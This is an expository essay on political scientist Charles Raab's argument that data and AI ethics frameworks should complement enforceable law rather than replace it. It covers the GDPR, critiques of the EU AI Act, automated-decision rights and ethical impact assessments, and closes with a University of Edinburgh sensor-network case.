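# Charles Raab on ethics frameworks and regulation in AI and data governance

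## Charles Raab and the spread of data ethics frameworks

Charles Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies how societies govern the use of personal information. From about 2015, governments, regulators and companies began to publish ethical principles for their use of data and artificial intelligence (AI), and to appoint boards to advise on them. Raab has followed this "turn to ethics" with sympathy but also caution. He thinks ethics should complement enforceable law, not replace it.

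In this field, an ethics framework is a set of principles, a code or a review procedure for guiding conduct, usually without legal sanctions. Regulation means binding rules, with a body that can enforce them. The most important example here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Independent public regulators called data protection authorities enforce it and can impose large fines. Most of its duties fall on data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data.

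Raab approaches ethics as a student of government rather than a philosopher. He joined the University of Edinburgh's staff in 1964 and held its Chair of Government from 1999 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2015, according to his staff page, *Professor Emeritus Charles Raab*. For decades he also worked on schools policy and European police co-operation. His interest in data protection dates back to at least 1982, when he edited a volume of conference proceedings on it. He later co-wrote a report on the "surveillance society" for the UK's Information Commissioner (2006) and advised a House of Lords committee on its surveillance inquiry. The Surveillance Studies Network, an association of scholars, gave him its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2024. He has also sat on several public ethics bodies, so he has taken part in some of the work he writes about.

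### Privacy regimes

With Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, Raab wrote *The Governance of Privacy* (2003, second edition 2006). Lawyers had produced most of the writing on data protection. Bennett and Raab asked instead what means a society has for protecting personal data, who uses them and how anyone could tell whether they work. They sorted these policy instruments into four groups:

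- transnational instruments, such as the privacy guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in 1980;
- regulatory instruments, meaning national laws and the authorities that enforce them;
- self-regulatory instruments, such as company commitments, codes of practice, standards and privacy seals;
- technical instruments, such as encryption and anonymous browsing.

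Students of public policy often call such a collection a toolbox. Looking back on the book, Bennett and Raab (2018), in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, explain why they thought the metaphor a poor one. Tools in a box are separate things, and a user can pick up one without regard to the rest. On that picture an account of regulation becomes a mechanical list: this law, that code, some company's seal. The instruments of data protection depend on one another. Some combinations reinforce each other and some conflict, and the result also depends on the people involved, among them policymakers, regulators, data controllers, technology developers, campaigners and the individuals whom the data describe. Bennett and Raab called the whole interdependent system a "privacy regime". (They never quite gave up the old vocabulary, and still write of "tools" and an "armory".)

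De-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from a dataset, is a technical instrument that depends on others. Researchers have shown that it does not reliably prevent people from being identified, so an organisation also needs a management procedure for assessing that risk, and preferably a published standard to check its work against. Instruments can also conflict. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum runs a certification scheme for companies that send personal data across borders. Bennett and Raab report that critics suspect its designers of wanting to undermine the stronger legal enforcement of the EU's regime.

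The book divided the work of a data protection authority into seven roles: ombudsman, auditor, consultant, educator, negotiator, policy adviser and enforcer. By 2018 its authors judged that the list still applied, though enforcement had become more prominent and authorities without strong powers, such as those in Canada and Australia, were under pressure to acquire them.

### What had changed by 2018

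The 2018 article is a "then and now" comparison in which Bennett and Raab examined how fifteen years of social media, smartphones and large-scale data analysis had affected each of the book's four groups of instruments. The most visible change was the increase in general privacy laws. About 43 countries had them in the mid-2000s, and by the end of 2016 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 jurisdictions that did. Instruments once tied to particular national traditions had also spread. Privacy impact assessments, for instance, were rare in Europe around 2000, but the GDPR now makes a version of them compulsory for high-risk processing.

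Bennett and Raab found no wholly new type of instrument. This may be partly because they deliberately kept their categories unchanged to make the comparison consistent, and they present the finding as a claim to examine in further empirical work, not as a measured result. The finding is still informative, because developments as different as the GDPR and modern anonymisation techniques fitted fairly easily into categories from 2003.

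Bennett and Raab's account of self-regulation bears most directly on ethics frameworks, because many of these are also self-regulatory. When the book came out, many businesses, especially in North America, were promoting voluntary codes as an alternative to privacy law. By 2018, that argument had lost ground outside the United States. Privacy laws had spread so far that global companies needed compliance systems anyway, and some found it simplest to apply the strictest standard, usually the EU's, everywhere. Companies that had raised their standards also made the free riders in their sector more visible, which put pressure on governments to act against the free riders. And self-regulation without a legal framework behind it had a disappointing record. Here Bennett and Raab rely on *Many Failures*, a 2011 history of American schemes by Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon.

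Codes and seals remained in use but became part of legal regulation. Bennett and Raab call this co-regulation, in which organisations adopt codes, assessments and certificates, backed by a regulator with the power to punish. The EU-US Privacy Shield, a data transfer agreement then in force, worked this way. Joining was voluntary, but companies that joined made a public promise, and the US Federal Trade Commission could take action against them for breaking it.

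The larger change, in their view, lay in the reasons people gave for using these instruments. The older "privacy paradigm" rested on the individual, who had a right to know about, consent to, see and correct the data that others held. Bennett and Raab identified four newer ideas that extended this paradigm or put it under strain:

- accountability, the duty to take responsibility for one's conduct and to explain and demonstrate it to others;
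- risk, meaning an effort to foresee and prevent harm, alongside the older language of rights;
- ethics, whose arrival they describe as a rediscovery;
- the social value of privacy, on the view that its loss damages groups and democratic life as well as individuals.

Bennett and Raab illustrate the point with an organisation's code of practice. Managers may treat the code as a way to demonstrate accountability, reduce risk or make employees more sensitive to ethical questions, and it will operate differently in each case even if the wording is identical. The four ideas are also not always compatible, and an emphasis on risk can conflict with rights. A 2009 review of EU data protection law by the research institute RAND Europe proposed enforcement based on harm and, as they note, never mentioned rights.

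### The turn to ethics

Writing on the ethics of computing predates 2015. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor asked what computer ethics was, and in 1998 the sociologist Gary Marx published 29 ethical questions to ask of any form of surveillance. Bennett and Raab observe that about half of Marx's questions could be answered using existing data protection principles. The rest concerned matters that the law handled poorly, such as psychological harm and whether the surveillance had a legitimate purpose. In the 2010s, institutions took up this ethical language. In *Information Privacy: Ethics and Accountability*, Raab (2017) described a "noticeable 'turn'" from reliance on legal regulation towards ethics, accountability and transparency. A year later, he and Bennett wrote more cautiously of a "partial shift".

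The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took the best-known early step. In September 2015 it issued an opinion, *Towards a New Digital Ethics*, with human dignity as its central value. It then set up an Ethics Advisory Group, which reported in 2018. In 2017 the European Commission relaunched its ethics group for science and new technologies, which dated from 1991, with new members. In the UK, ethics groups appeared for biometrics and forensics, digital policing, and data science.

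Businesses had started a little earlier. The Information Accountability Foundation, which works with companies and other data controllers, ran a "Big Data Ethics" project from 2013 and settled on five values for data analysis: beneficial, progressive, sustainable, respectful and fair. As Bennett and Raab explained, "beneficial" meant that an organisation should define the gains from its analysis, and who receives them, and weigh these against the risks. "Progressive" meant that the analysis should achieve more than doing without it, and that the organisation should use the less risky of two equally effective methods. "Fair" meant increasing opportunities and protecting people from risky actions, which is quite different from what fairness means in data protection law or moral philosophy. Much of this is risk management described in ethical terms. Bennett and Raab nonetheless thought that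 some of the project's questions, such as who benefits and who bears the risk, would be new to people who build information systems and could encourage them to go beyond routine compliance. They declined to predict whether the "ethical clothing" was a passing fashion.

The UK Cabinet Office published its *Data Science Ethical Framework* in May 2016, a 17-page guide for civil servants with six principles: start with a clear user need and public benefit, intrude as little as necessary, build robust models, be alert to public perceptions, be as open and accountable as possible, and keep data secure. Raab and Clarke (2016), in *Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework*, found the guidance sketchy and its underlying idea of ethics confused. Officials were revising the framework the following year. They reported in the Government Digital Service's *Updating the data science ethical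 framework* (2017) that they had held roundtables with specialists in data science, law and philosophy, and had learnt how useful the document was for structuring conversations between data scientists and policymakers.

By the end of the decade attention had moved to AI, and the documents had grown longer. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission produced guidelines for "trustworthy AI". As Hijmans and Raab (2021) describe in *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond*, the guidelines have four principles at the top: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Seven requirements follow, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, and then a checklist of 60 questions and 69 sub-questions for testing an AI system. The guidelines became widely known amid a "welter" of similar material from other organisations.

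Ethics frameworks multiplied in Europe just as the EU was completing its most demanding privacy law to date, the GDPR. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, recalls puzzlement at a Brussels panel in January 2018 over what was left to discuss, given that legislators had just settled these questions after years of negotiation. Part of Hasselbalch's explanation is that more groups had become involved. Privacy experts and national commissioners had drawn up the EU's 1995 data protection directive without business taking part, whereas civil liberties groups, consumer organisations and American companies all lobbied over the GDPR. Hasselbalch sees the ethics initiatives that followed as places where such interests continued to negotiate the meaning of "data ethics", which still had no shared definition. Hasselbalch sat on both the Danish government's data ethics committee and the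 Commission's AI expert group, and is therefore well placed to describe these developments but not a detached observer.

Bennett and Raab put more weight on the limits of the law. They thought the new ideas reflected some dissatisfaction with a paradigm that dated from a simpler information environment and had little to offer where data processing harmed groups or raised ethical problems that the law did not cover. The two explanations are compatible, since a company could take up ethics both because the law left real questions open and because it wanted to influence the answers.

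### Raab's writings on ethics

Raab came to the subject through accountability. *The Meaning of 'Accountability' in the Information Privacy Context* (Raab 2012) looked back on about forty years of innovations in privacy policy, a few of them durable and widely respected, others with few adopters and many scoffers. His essay on ethics and accountability, written in September 2016 and published in 2017, critically examined the ethical approaches that organisations were developing as they prepared to comply with data protection law, including the GDPR. His critique of the Cabinet Office framework, written with Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic, dates from the same autumn.

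Bennett and Raab next published their reassessment of *The Governance of Privacy*, which appeared online in September 2018 and in print in the journal *Regulation & Governance* in July 2020. By then Raab had turned to AI. His *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics* (2020) describes a "flourishing but confusing debate" and a rush to define principles. According to the abstract, the article discusses research ethics, then examples of recent frameworks, then impact assessments that include ethical and social issues. It ends with questions about governance and how to make ethics-based judgements.

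Raab's fullest statement is his 2021 article with Hielke Hijmans, a professor of data protection law in Brussels who was also president of the Litigation Chamber of the Belgian data protection authority. It began in 2018 as a paper on the GDPR alone. For the 2021 version, Hijmans and Raab added a discussion of the EU's AI Act, then a Commission proposal, so their comments apply to the draft, not the law the EU eventually adopted. They make the arguments jointly, and nothing in the article identifies Raab's share.

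The record is thin after 2021. Raab co-edited a journal issue on the ethical and legal challenges of surveillance technologies in 2022, and contributed to a working paper on data-driven healthcare in the UK and Japan in 2023. Alexandru's lecture for Edinburgh informatics students, *Information Privacy, Accountability and Ethics*, builds on an undated presentation by Raab. The last item on AI in the University of Edinburgh's list of his writings is a blog post of 13 November 2023, "Reflections on 'Safe' AI".

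## The case against ethics codes as a substitute for law

Hijmans and Raab want organisations that use personal data to develop an ethical culture, "not as a substitute for enforceable legislation but as a complement to it". They put compliance with the law first, and see the GDPR's strength in its clear rules and sanctions. They see ethics partly as a way to prevent minimalism, where a company does no more than work through a legal checklist.

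Their reasons for refusing the substitution are scattered through the article, and they never set them out as a formal argument. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. People who promote ethics frameworks often leave their terms undefined.
2. The frameworks carry moral force but no sanctions.
3. The organisations that adopt them may have commercial or political reasons to carry on as before.
4. An organisation can therefore take up ethical language, leave its conduct unchanged and suffer no penalty.

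On the first premise, Hijmans and Raab complain that it is often unclear what the turn to ethics amounts to, which practices it forbids, and to whom. But the law is vague too, so vagueness alone cannot be what is wrong with ethics codes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable without defining it, and Hijmans and Raab call fairness, a central requirement of data protection law, "highly complex and ambiguous". The important difference is who settles a disagreement about a vague word. Under the GDPR, a regulator or a court does, and the company has to accept the answer, whereas a company usually decides for itself what its own code means.

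Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) offer another defence of vague principles in *Ethics as a Service*, comparing them to a constitution, which nobody expects to regulate medical appliances. This is a fair reply to people who want principles to be instructions, but it gives little support to using principles in place of law, because a constitution has legislation and courts to give it effect. Morley and colleagues do not use the comparison to argue for replacing law. They had earlier reviewed tools for turning principles into design practice, and found almost all of them either too strict to suit different contexts or so flexible that they invited "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for show.

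The second premise may underrate moral force. Hijmans and Raab point to the controversies over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, as signs that the public may demand better treatment because something is "not right", whether or not it is illegal. They add that people find this hard to do when they cannot see how or why an organisation is using their data. Pressure can also leave a company with no ethics board at all. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) recall in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* that Google set up an AI ethics board in 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after Google staff and the public criticised the board's membership and remit.

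Hijmans and Raab think that convenience, commercial gain and the policy goals of public bodies usually take precedence when organisations process personal data. They also see "genuine ferment and re-assessment" among practitioners who want guidance beyond legal compliance, though they give no examples. Facebook and Microsoft had both called for more regulation by 2019, which might have been sincere or might have been an attempt to shape the rules. The case against substituting ethics codes for law doesn't depend on a company's motives, because a well-meaning manager can leave or lose an argument with the sales department, and the company's sincerity in adopting a code gives a customer who is harmed as a result no additional claim.

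Hijmans and Raab say it is easy to show "cosmetic ethical wrappers" disguising what businesses and governments do with data. They don't estimate how common this is, but the risk alone makes ethics codes a poor replacement for law.

### Accountability

Many ethics frameworks promise accountability, a word with several meanings. Article 24 of the GDPR requires a data controller to take measures to comply with the law and to be able to show that it has done so. Hijmans and Raab call both duties legal responsibility. In their usage, an accountable organisation also tries to respect the principles behind the law and explains its conduct even where no provision requires it to.

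Delacroix and Wagner take a stricter definition of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. For Bovens, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality of the actor's own behaviour. Hijmans and Raab use the term in a wider sense that is closer to the virtue.

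It helps to keep three things apart:

- legal responsibility, which settles who must do what under the law;
- giving an account, which means explaining one's conduct to others and showing evidence for it;
- facing sanctions if the explanation is not good enough.

Suppose a retailer's ethics code promises never to charge a customer more because its data suggest that the customer will pay. The retailer complies with the GDPR, puts a director in charge of the code and publishes a yearly report on it. Then it starts to set prices this way, within the law, and its next report calls the change "personalisation". The retailer can call itself accountable because it has accepted its legal responsibilities and reported on its conduct, but no one outside the company has the power to punish it for breaking the promise.

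Hijmans and Raab find it hard to imagine a data protection authority imposing a large fine on a company for neglecting ethical considerations that the GDPR does not explicitly require. They think a court might examine a company's ethical choices when someone sues for compensation, although the claim would still have to be based on a breach of the GDPR.

Professional codes often have the same gap in enforcement. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, members are to treat violations as inconsistent with membership. Delacroix and Wagner could not tell from the code or its enforcement procedures whether the society would expel a violator. Google's old motto, "don't be evil", had no forum to judge violations. Eric Schmidt, then the company's chief executive, explained that evil was whatever co-founder Sergey Brin said it was.

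### The draft AI Act

Laws can also use ethical language as decoration, and Hijmans and Raab accuse the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 of doing so. The proposal banned a few practices, placed detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, required some others to disclose that they were AI, and left the rest to voluntary codes of conduct.

An EU law begins with recitals, which explain its purposes and help courts interpret it. The articles that follow set out the binding duties. Hijmans and Raab found the proposal's recitals and explanatory memorandum "rhetorically impressive" on trust, privacy and non-discrimination, but the articles much poorer. They quote Roger Clarke, Raab's co-author on the Cabinet Office critique, who searched the body of the proposal for "fairness", "human autonomy", "explicability" and other key terms from the guidelines of the Commission's own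 expert group, and did not find them. Regulators would mainly enforce the articles, so Hijmans and Raab called the rest "ethical window-dressing".

Searching for words is a rough test of which values the draft protects, and it is a little misleading here. Hijmans and Raab list transparency among the values missing from the articles, yet they discuss Article 52 of the same draft, which imposed transparency duties on certain systems. The draft also required human oversight of high-risk systems, which protects autonomy whether or not the word appears.

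Hijmans and Raab's objections to the draft's articles are more convincing. They cite the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who showed how narrow wording weakened the bans on manipulation and on biometric identification by the police. They also cite a joint opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities criticised the draft for neglecting individuals' rights and remedies. Under the draft, an AI company would answer to a market regulator, but a person its system had treated unfairly would have no right to complain to that regulator or to demand an explanation. Hijmans and Raab thought the GDPR's individual rights could have served as a model. They suspected that ethics was the weaker commitment in a proposal presented as limited to the "minimum necessary requirements".

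In *Would the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Deliver the Necessary Protections?*, Clarke (2021) was harsher about the voluntary codes, calling the article that encouraged them "the cheapest possible form of window-dressing". Clarke also complained that the Commission had not even pointed companies to its own expert group's guidelines. The explanatory memorandum mentioned the guidelines, but it was not part of the binding text. Clarke blamed corporate lobbying, but offered this as a "reasonable supposition", without direct evidence.

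### What Clarke's scores measure

Hijmans and Raab also use figures from Clarke, who had merged a large collection of published principles for responsible AI into a list of 50 under ten themes. The list ranges from procedural steps, such as auditing safeguards, to respecting people's autonomy and providing effective remedies. The expert group's non-binding guidelines covered 37 of the 50, or 74%. Hijmans and Raab report that the draft AI Act scored only 50%, with large differences between its risk levels.

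In an earlier exercise of this kind, Clarke (2019) compared the OECD's AI principles with the list and found passages similar in meaning to 20 items, or 40%. An item counted even if the OECD text covered it only partly or expressed it weakly. One item on Clarke's list, for example, requires a human to review a system's decisions before anyone acts on them. The OECD asked only for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". Clarke pointed out that this obliges no one to review anything, but still counted it as a match. Each item is also worth one point, so auditing safeguards counts as much as complying with human rights law.

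A score of this kind measures coverage, so it is useful for finding omissions. The fall from 74% to 50% suggests that many of the experts' commitments did not reach the Commission's draft. But the score doesn't measure how demanding a commitment is, whether anyone can enforce it, or whether it changes what companies do. A law that covers half the list and provides for fines may well protect people better than guidelines that cover three quarters of it. Ranking the two documents by their percentages would assume that good wording can make up for missing enforcement, which Hijmans and Raab deny.

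Delacroix and Wagner also criticise the expert group's guidelines, which did well on Clarke's list. They argue that the first draft, of December 2018, stripped fundamental rights of much of their legal meaning by reducing them to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm", and that the final version of 2019 carried the same danger. They also found that the guidelines defined neither the institutions nor the accountability mechanisms needed to put them into practice. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had sat on the expert group, called the result ethics washing.

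### The Act as adopted

The final text of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, met several of these criticisms at least in part. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken can complain to the national market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems significantly harms them. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that use AI to assess credit, to examine a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 1 now includes "trustworthy" AI and the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's purposes. The Act also allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

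Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework*, argues that the right to an explanation is hardly a right at all. A person can learn what role the AI system played and the "main elements of the decision", but not the reasoning that produced the system's output. Clarke again calls the fine words in the recitals a "facade". The right is narrow but not worthless, since someone who learns the main grounds on which a bank refused a loan has something to contest. The right to complain is also limited, because it brings the complainant no compensation.

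Clarke also graded the Act's rules for high-risk systems a "Very Bad Fail". This grade comes from a new set of 16 criteria for regulatory regimes, so it is not comparable with the 50% for the draft. Clarke concedes that the scores are subjective and that the assessment was part of a critique.

Other criticisms still apply. The ban on manipulative systems covers only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the police may still use live biometric identification for a range of purposes. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021) had called for a ban on emotion recognition, but the Act bans it only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A provider may also decide that its own system is not high-risk because, for instance, it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The provider must document that decision and cannot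 exempt a system that profiles people. Codes of conduct for lower-risk systems are still voluntary. The expert group's principles appear in the final text, but in a recital that describes them as non-binding and as material for those codes.

Most of the high-risk duties, including the fundamental rights assessments, do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps that applies from December 2026. But until December 2027, a company that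 uses AI to choose between job applicants can treat much of the Act like an ethics code, as a statement of what it ought to do.

### A designed link between ethics and law

Delacroix and Wagner are blunter than Hijmans and Raab about corporate motives. They call the true purpose of companies' ethics boards and guidelines "political, not ethical". On their account, a board succeeds if it prevents legal regulation, or at least narrows it. They support this sweeping claim about intentions more with the timing and politics of such initiatives than with evidence from inside companies. Hijmans and Raab's position, that some of the interest in ethics is sincere and some cosmetic, is easier to defend.

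Delacroix and Wagner object to the assumption that more ethics means less regulation and vice versa, not to ethics itself. They see ethics as the open question of how we should live, and think it should act as the law's "critical best friend". Companies and governments misuse ethics when they present it as a set of finished answers.

Delacroix and Wagner's model is British medicine, where the relationship between ethics and law took decades to develop. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 court case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. Critics objected that the courts had handed legal questions over to the profession, which is the kind of substitution Hijmans and Raab warn against. The courts have since narrowed the test, notably on what doctors must tell patients about risks. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which registers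 doctors, mainly listed misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration, but it then began to set out what good practice requires. Delacroix and Wagner also value the growing role of lay people, for example on the tribunals that review detention under mental health law.

Delacroix and Wagner want computing to develop professional bodies of this kind, which would write standards together with the public and expel members who break them. They argue that the state must provide sanctions where a profession will not. They examine in detail a 2019 Quebec bill that would have extended engineers' licensing rules to computing. Software developers could then have lost their licences, a kind of consequence that most ethics codes leave out. Engineering bodies welcomed the bill, while a coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner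 thought it far too broad, since it could have covered almost any software, and suggested starting with a few high-risk uses, such as data-driven political campaigning. But they liked Quebec's existing disciplinary councils, which operate under rules fixed by law.

Hijmans and Raab decline to design a model, so Delacroix and Wagner's proposal is more concrete. It is also harder to carry over from medicine than they acknowledge. A doctor usually makes an identifiable decision about a patient and can refuse to act. The engineers who build an AI product seldom decide what it is for or who will use it, and a professional body that can expel them has no power over the company that makes those decisions. Delacroix and Wagner accept that the two fields differ and that empirical research is needed to find out whether professionals and the public could write such standards together. They also say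 that the professional bodies they propose presuppose "robust top-down regulation", and they agree with Hijmans and Raab on the need for it.

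## What ethical judgement adds to legal compliance

Ethics can keep legal compliance from becoming a checklist exercise. Hijmans and Raab also make the stronger argument that even an organisation that wants only to comply with the GDPR can't apply it mechanically, because several of its provisions require a judgement about what is good or bad for people.

### Where the GDPR calls for judgement

Openly ethical language is rare in the GDPR. Its fourth recital declares that data processing "should be designed to serve mankind", and the word "dignity" appears in only one article, on employment. Hijmans and Raab find more ethical content in some of the working provisions:

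- Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data fairly, but does not define fairness.
- Article 6(1)(f) lets a company use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it.
- Article 24 requires a data controller to take account of "the risks of varying likelihood and severity" to people's rights.

An engineer may be able to estimate how likely a data leak is, but deciding whether a small chance of discrimination is worse than a large chance of minor embarrassment takes a different kind of judgement, and the GDPR provides no scale for it. Hijmans and Raab argue that balancing becomes ethical when it involves moral values or human rights, and especially when someone has to apply a vague rule to a new situation. They do not claim that every such decision needs deep ethical thought.

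An invented case shows the limits of the legal text. A chain of gyms records when its members swipe in, and wants to use these records to predict who is about to cancel and send them a discount. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** Keeping customers is a lawful aim, and a recital of the GDPR accepts that direct marketing can qualify. The text more or less settles this.
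2. **Is the processing necessary?** The gym may use only the data it needs. If a monthly count of visits predicts cancellations as well as exact swipe times do, it should use the count. This is mainly a question of fact, though someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up.
3. **Do the members' interests override the gym's?** Judgement begins here, because Article 6 assigns no weights. A member may have stopped coming because of an illness or a death in the family, and might find the email intrusive. But most people would expect a gym to notice their absence, so a reasonable manager could go ahead.
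4. **What if the gym changes its plan?** Suppose the predictions show that the most profitable members are those who have stopped coming but still pay, as long as nobody reminds them. The gym now uses the same data to leave them off its mailing list. The GDPR has no specific rule about exploiting forgetfulness. The manager has to decide whether this is fair, and it is hard to see how it could be.
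5. **What must the gym do in any case?** It must tell members how it uses their data, and stop using the data for marketing if they object. The text settles this, however much money the gym would lose.

Hijmans and Raab warn against treating a right as one more interest to trade off. Data protection is a human right in EU law, and they insist that any balancing must respect its essence, particularly when the right is weighed against an economic interest or mere convenience. Otherwise a small saving for each of a million customers could outweigh a serious harm to one of them. Raab had already criticised the metaphor of balancing in his 1999 essay *From Balancing to Steering*.

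The warning is hard to apply because Article 6(1)(f) allows commercial interests to prevail in some cases, and Hijmans and Raab do not say how to tell the essence of the right from the part that is open to negotiation. They are more helpful on what should be weighed. For example, patients who don't trust a clinic with their data may give it false information, which makes both their care and official statistics worse. A health authority that weighs "privacy" against "the public benefit" therefore overlooks the ways privacy itself benefits the public. Hijmans and Raab leave open whether a society may require people to hand over data for a greater good, such as cancer research, but think individuals should at least have a say.

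Legislators can also make the judgement in advance. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the balancing exercise for a short list of purposes, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. This saves time and makes the law more predictable, but the provision no longer requires an organisation that relies on the list to consider whether the people affected have the stronger claim.

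### Human intervention as a legal right

Article 22 of the GDPR is Hijmans and Raab's main example of an ethical value that has become a legal right. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand that a human intervene.

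The article rests on the belief that humans should make important decisions about people. Hijmans and Raab acknowledge the opposing argument that a well-trained algorithm may be less biased than an official and make fewer mistakes, but they are concerned about the people it gets wrong. Those people may not fit the category in which the system has placed them, probably can't find out how it reached its result, and may face an extremely high burden of proof. For example, the former wife of a German president had to sue Google over offensive search suggestions attached to her name. Her lawsuit was not based on Article 22, but it illustrates their point that people need the means to use a right as well as the right itself.

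The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and in 2021 the government asked whether it should delete Article 22, as an official taskforce had proposed. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, objected and suggested extending it to cover partly automated decisions. Parliament did neither, and in the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which permit most automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

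A person in the UK can therefore still ask for a human to intervene after a solely automated decision, but has lost the general right not to be subject to one. Turning an ethical value into a legal right makes it enforceable, but a later parliament can weaken or remove that right. Applying the law also still requires judgement. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and someone has to decide whether a clerk who approves hundreds of computer recommendations an hour is meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations on this point.

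### Wider impact assessments

The GDPR requires organisations to put some of this judgement in writing through data protection impact assessments. They must describe the planned processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people's rights and the measures to address those risks. Hijmans and Raab want organisations to use these assessments to encourage ethical behaviour, not mainly to prove compliance.

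Raab had already argued that this kind of assessment was too narrow. While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, Wright and Raab (2014), in *Privacy principles, risks and harms*, objected to "data protection impact assessment" replacing the older "privacy impact assessment". The two procedures are almost identical, but data protection concerns only information about people. Roger Clarke had distinguished three other types of privacy in 1997: privacy of the body, of behaviour and of communications. Wright and Raab worked with a later list of seven types, proposed principles for those that data protection neglects, and drew up a table of the harms that could follow from violating each principle. The table, based on desk research and argument, can prompt an assessor to ask better questions, but it doesn't show how common the harms are.

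An airport scanner that sees through clothing might raise few problems in a data protection assessment if it deletes each image at once. A privacy assessment would also cover whether the scan is an acceptable intrusion on the body. In 2012, David Wright and Raab proposed a still wider "surveillance impact assessment", which covers effects on other rights, on groups and on society. It could examine whether staff scan some ethnic groups more often than others, or whether people become used to intrusive searches. Wright's "ethical impact assessment", from 2011, also goes beyond data protection and applies to information technology in general. The GDPR requires only a data protection assessment, so an organisation has to choose to do more.

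Many organisations have since published tools for assessing the ethics of AI. Ayling and Chapman (2021) examined what these tools contain in *Putting AI ethics to work*. They collected 169 documents between May 2019 and December 2020, discarded those that offered only principles or discussion, and kept 39 with a practical tool. They then compared the tools with established practice in fields such as environmental protection and financial auditing.

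The tools followed the form of impact assessment but lacked much of its substance. All 16 that Ayling and Chapman classed as impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, but only five let affected people take part. In many countries, by contrast, the law gives the public a role in assessing the environmental impact of a new road or dam. Almost all of the 39 tools were for internal use, and only five had any external element, such as outside verification or a public register. Developers and managers filled them in, and usually nobody had to publish the results. Ayling and Chapman quote Raab's remark that an organisation marking its own homework "cannot make valid claims to be trustworthy".

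This result is awkward for anyone who hopes ethics will make compliance more than a checklist exercise, since ethics now seems to have its own checklists. However, Ayling and Chapman read the documents without observing anyone using them, and whether a questionnaire prompts serious discussion or cuts it short can vary between companies. They also note that their small team could not check the coding as thoroughly as they would have liked. But *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which draws on several surveys of such tools, also concludes that most of them rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, and that this limits the change they can produce.

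### Sensors at the University of Edinburgh

Raab had a chance to try these ideas at his own university, Edinburgh. In 2016 it began building a network for the "internet of things", meaning sensors and other everyday objects that send data online. The university set up a Governance and Ethics Action Group to write principles and advise on projects. *Ethical and Responsible IoT* (Domínguez, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's first two years. Raab is one of the paper's four authors, three of whom formed the core of the group, so the account comes from participants, though it is fairly self-critical.

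The first pilot project took place in a new open-plan office, before the group was fully running. Engineers attached sensors to the chairs and door of a meeting room, and placed others near desks to measure light, temperature and humidity. The project manager recorded in a privacy impact assessment that the sensors would capture no personal data. Staff received an email, and a notice went up on the meeting-room wall. In later interviews and focus groups, staff said they had not really learned what the project was for. Many were uneasy about the sensors near their desks and feared a "foot in the door" for further monitoring. Some thought the project should have started from their health and comfort instead of managers' wish for efficiency. The project had met the usual data protection standards, but those standards did not cover most of what bothered staff.

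In the main library, students struggled to find a free seat among more than 2,000 desks. Most of the sensors in an early trial were soon stolen or vandalised. The library turned to data from its entrance gates, and then proposed to estimate how full each area was from the Wi-Fi connections of phones and laptops. The group thought this too complicated to explain in a short questionnaire, so it rejected a proposed survey and ran focus groups with students and academic staff. One problem they discussed was whether the university could properly reuse data it had collected for providing an internet connection. Another was that data protection law requires an organisation to collect no more data than it needs, but the developers might have to collect too much for a while to find out how much they needed.

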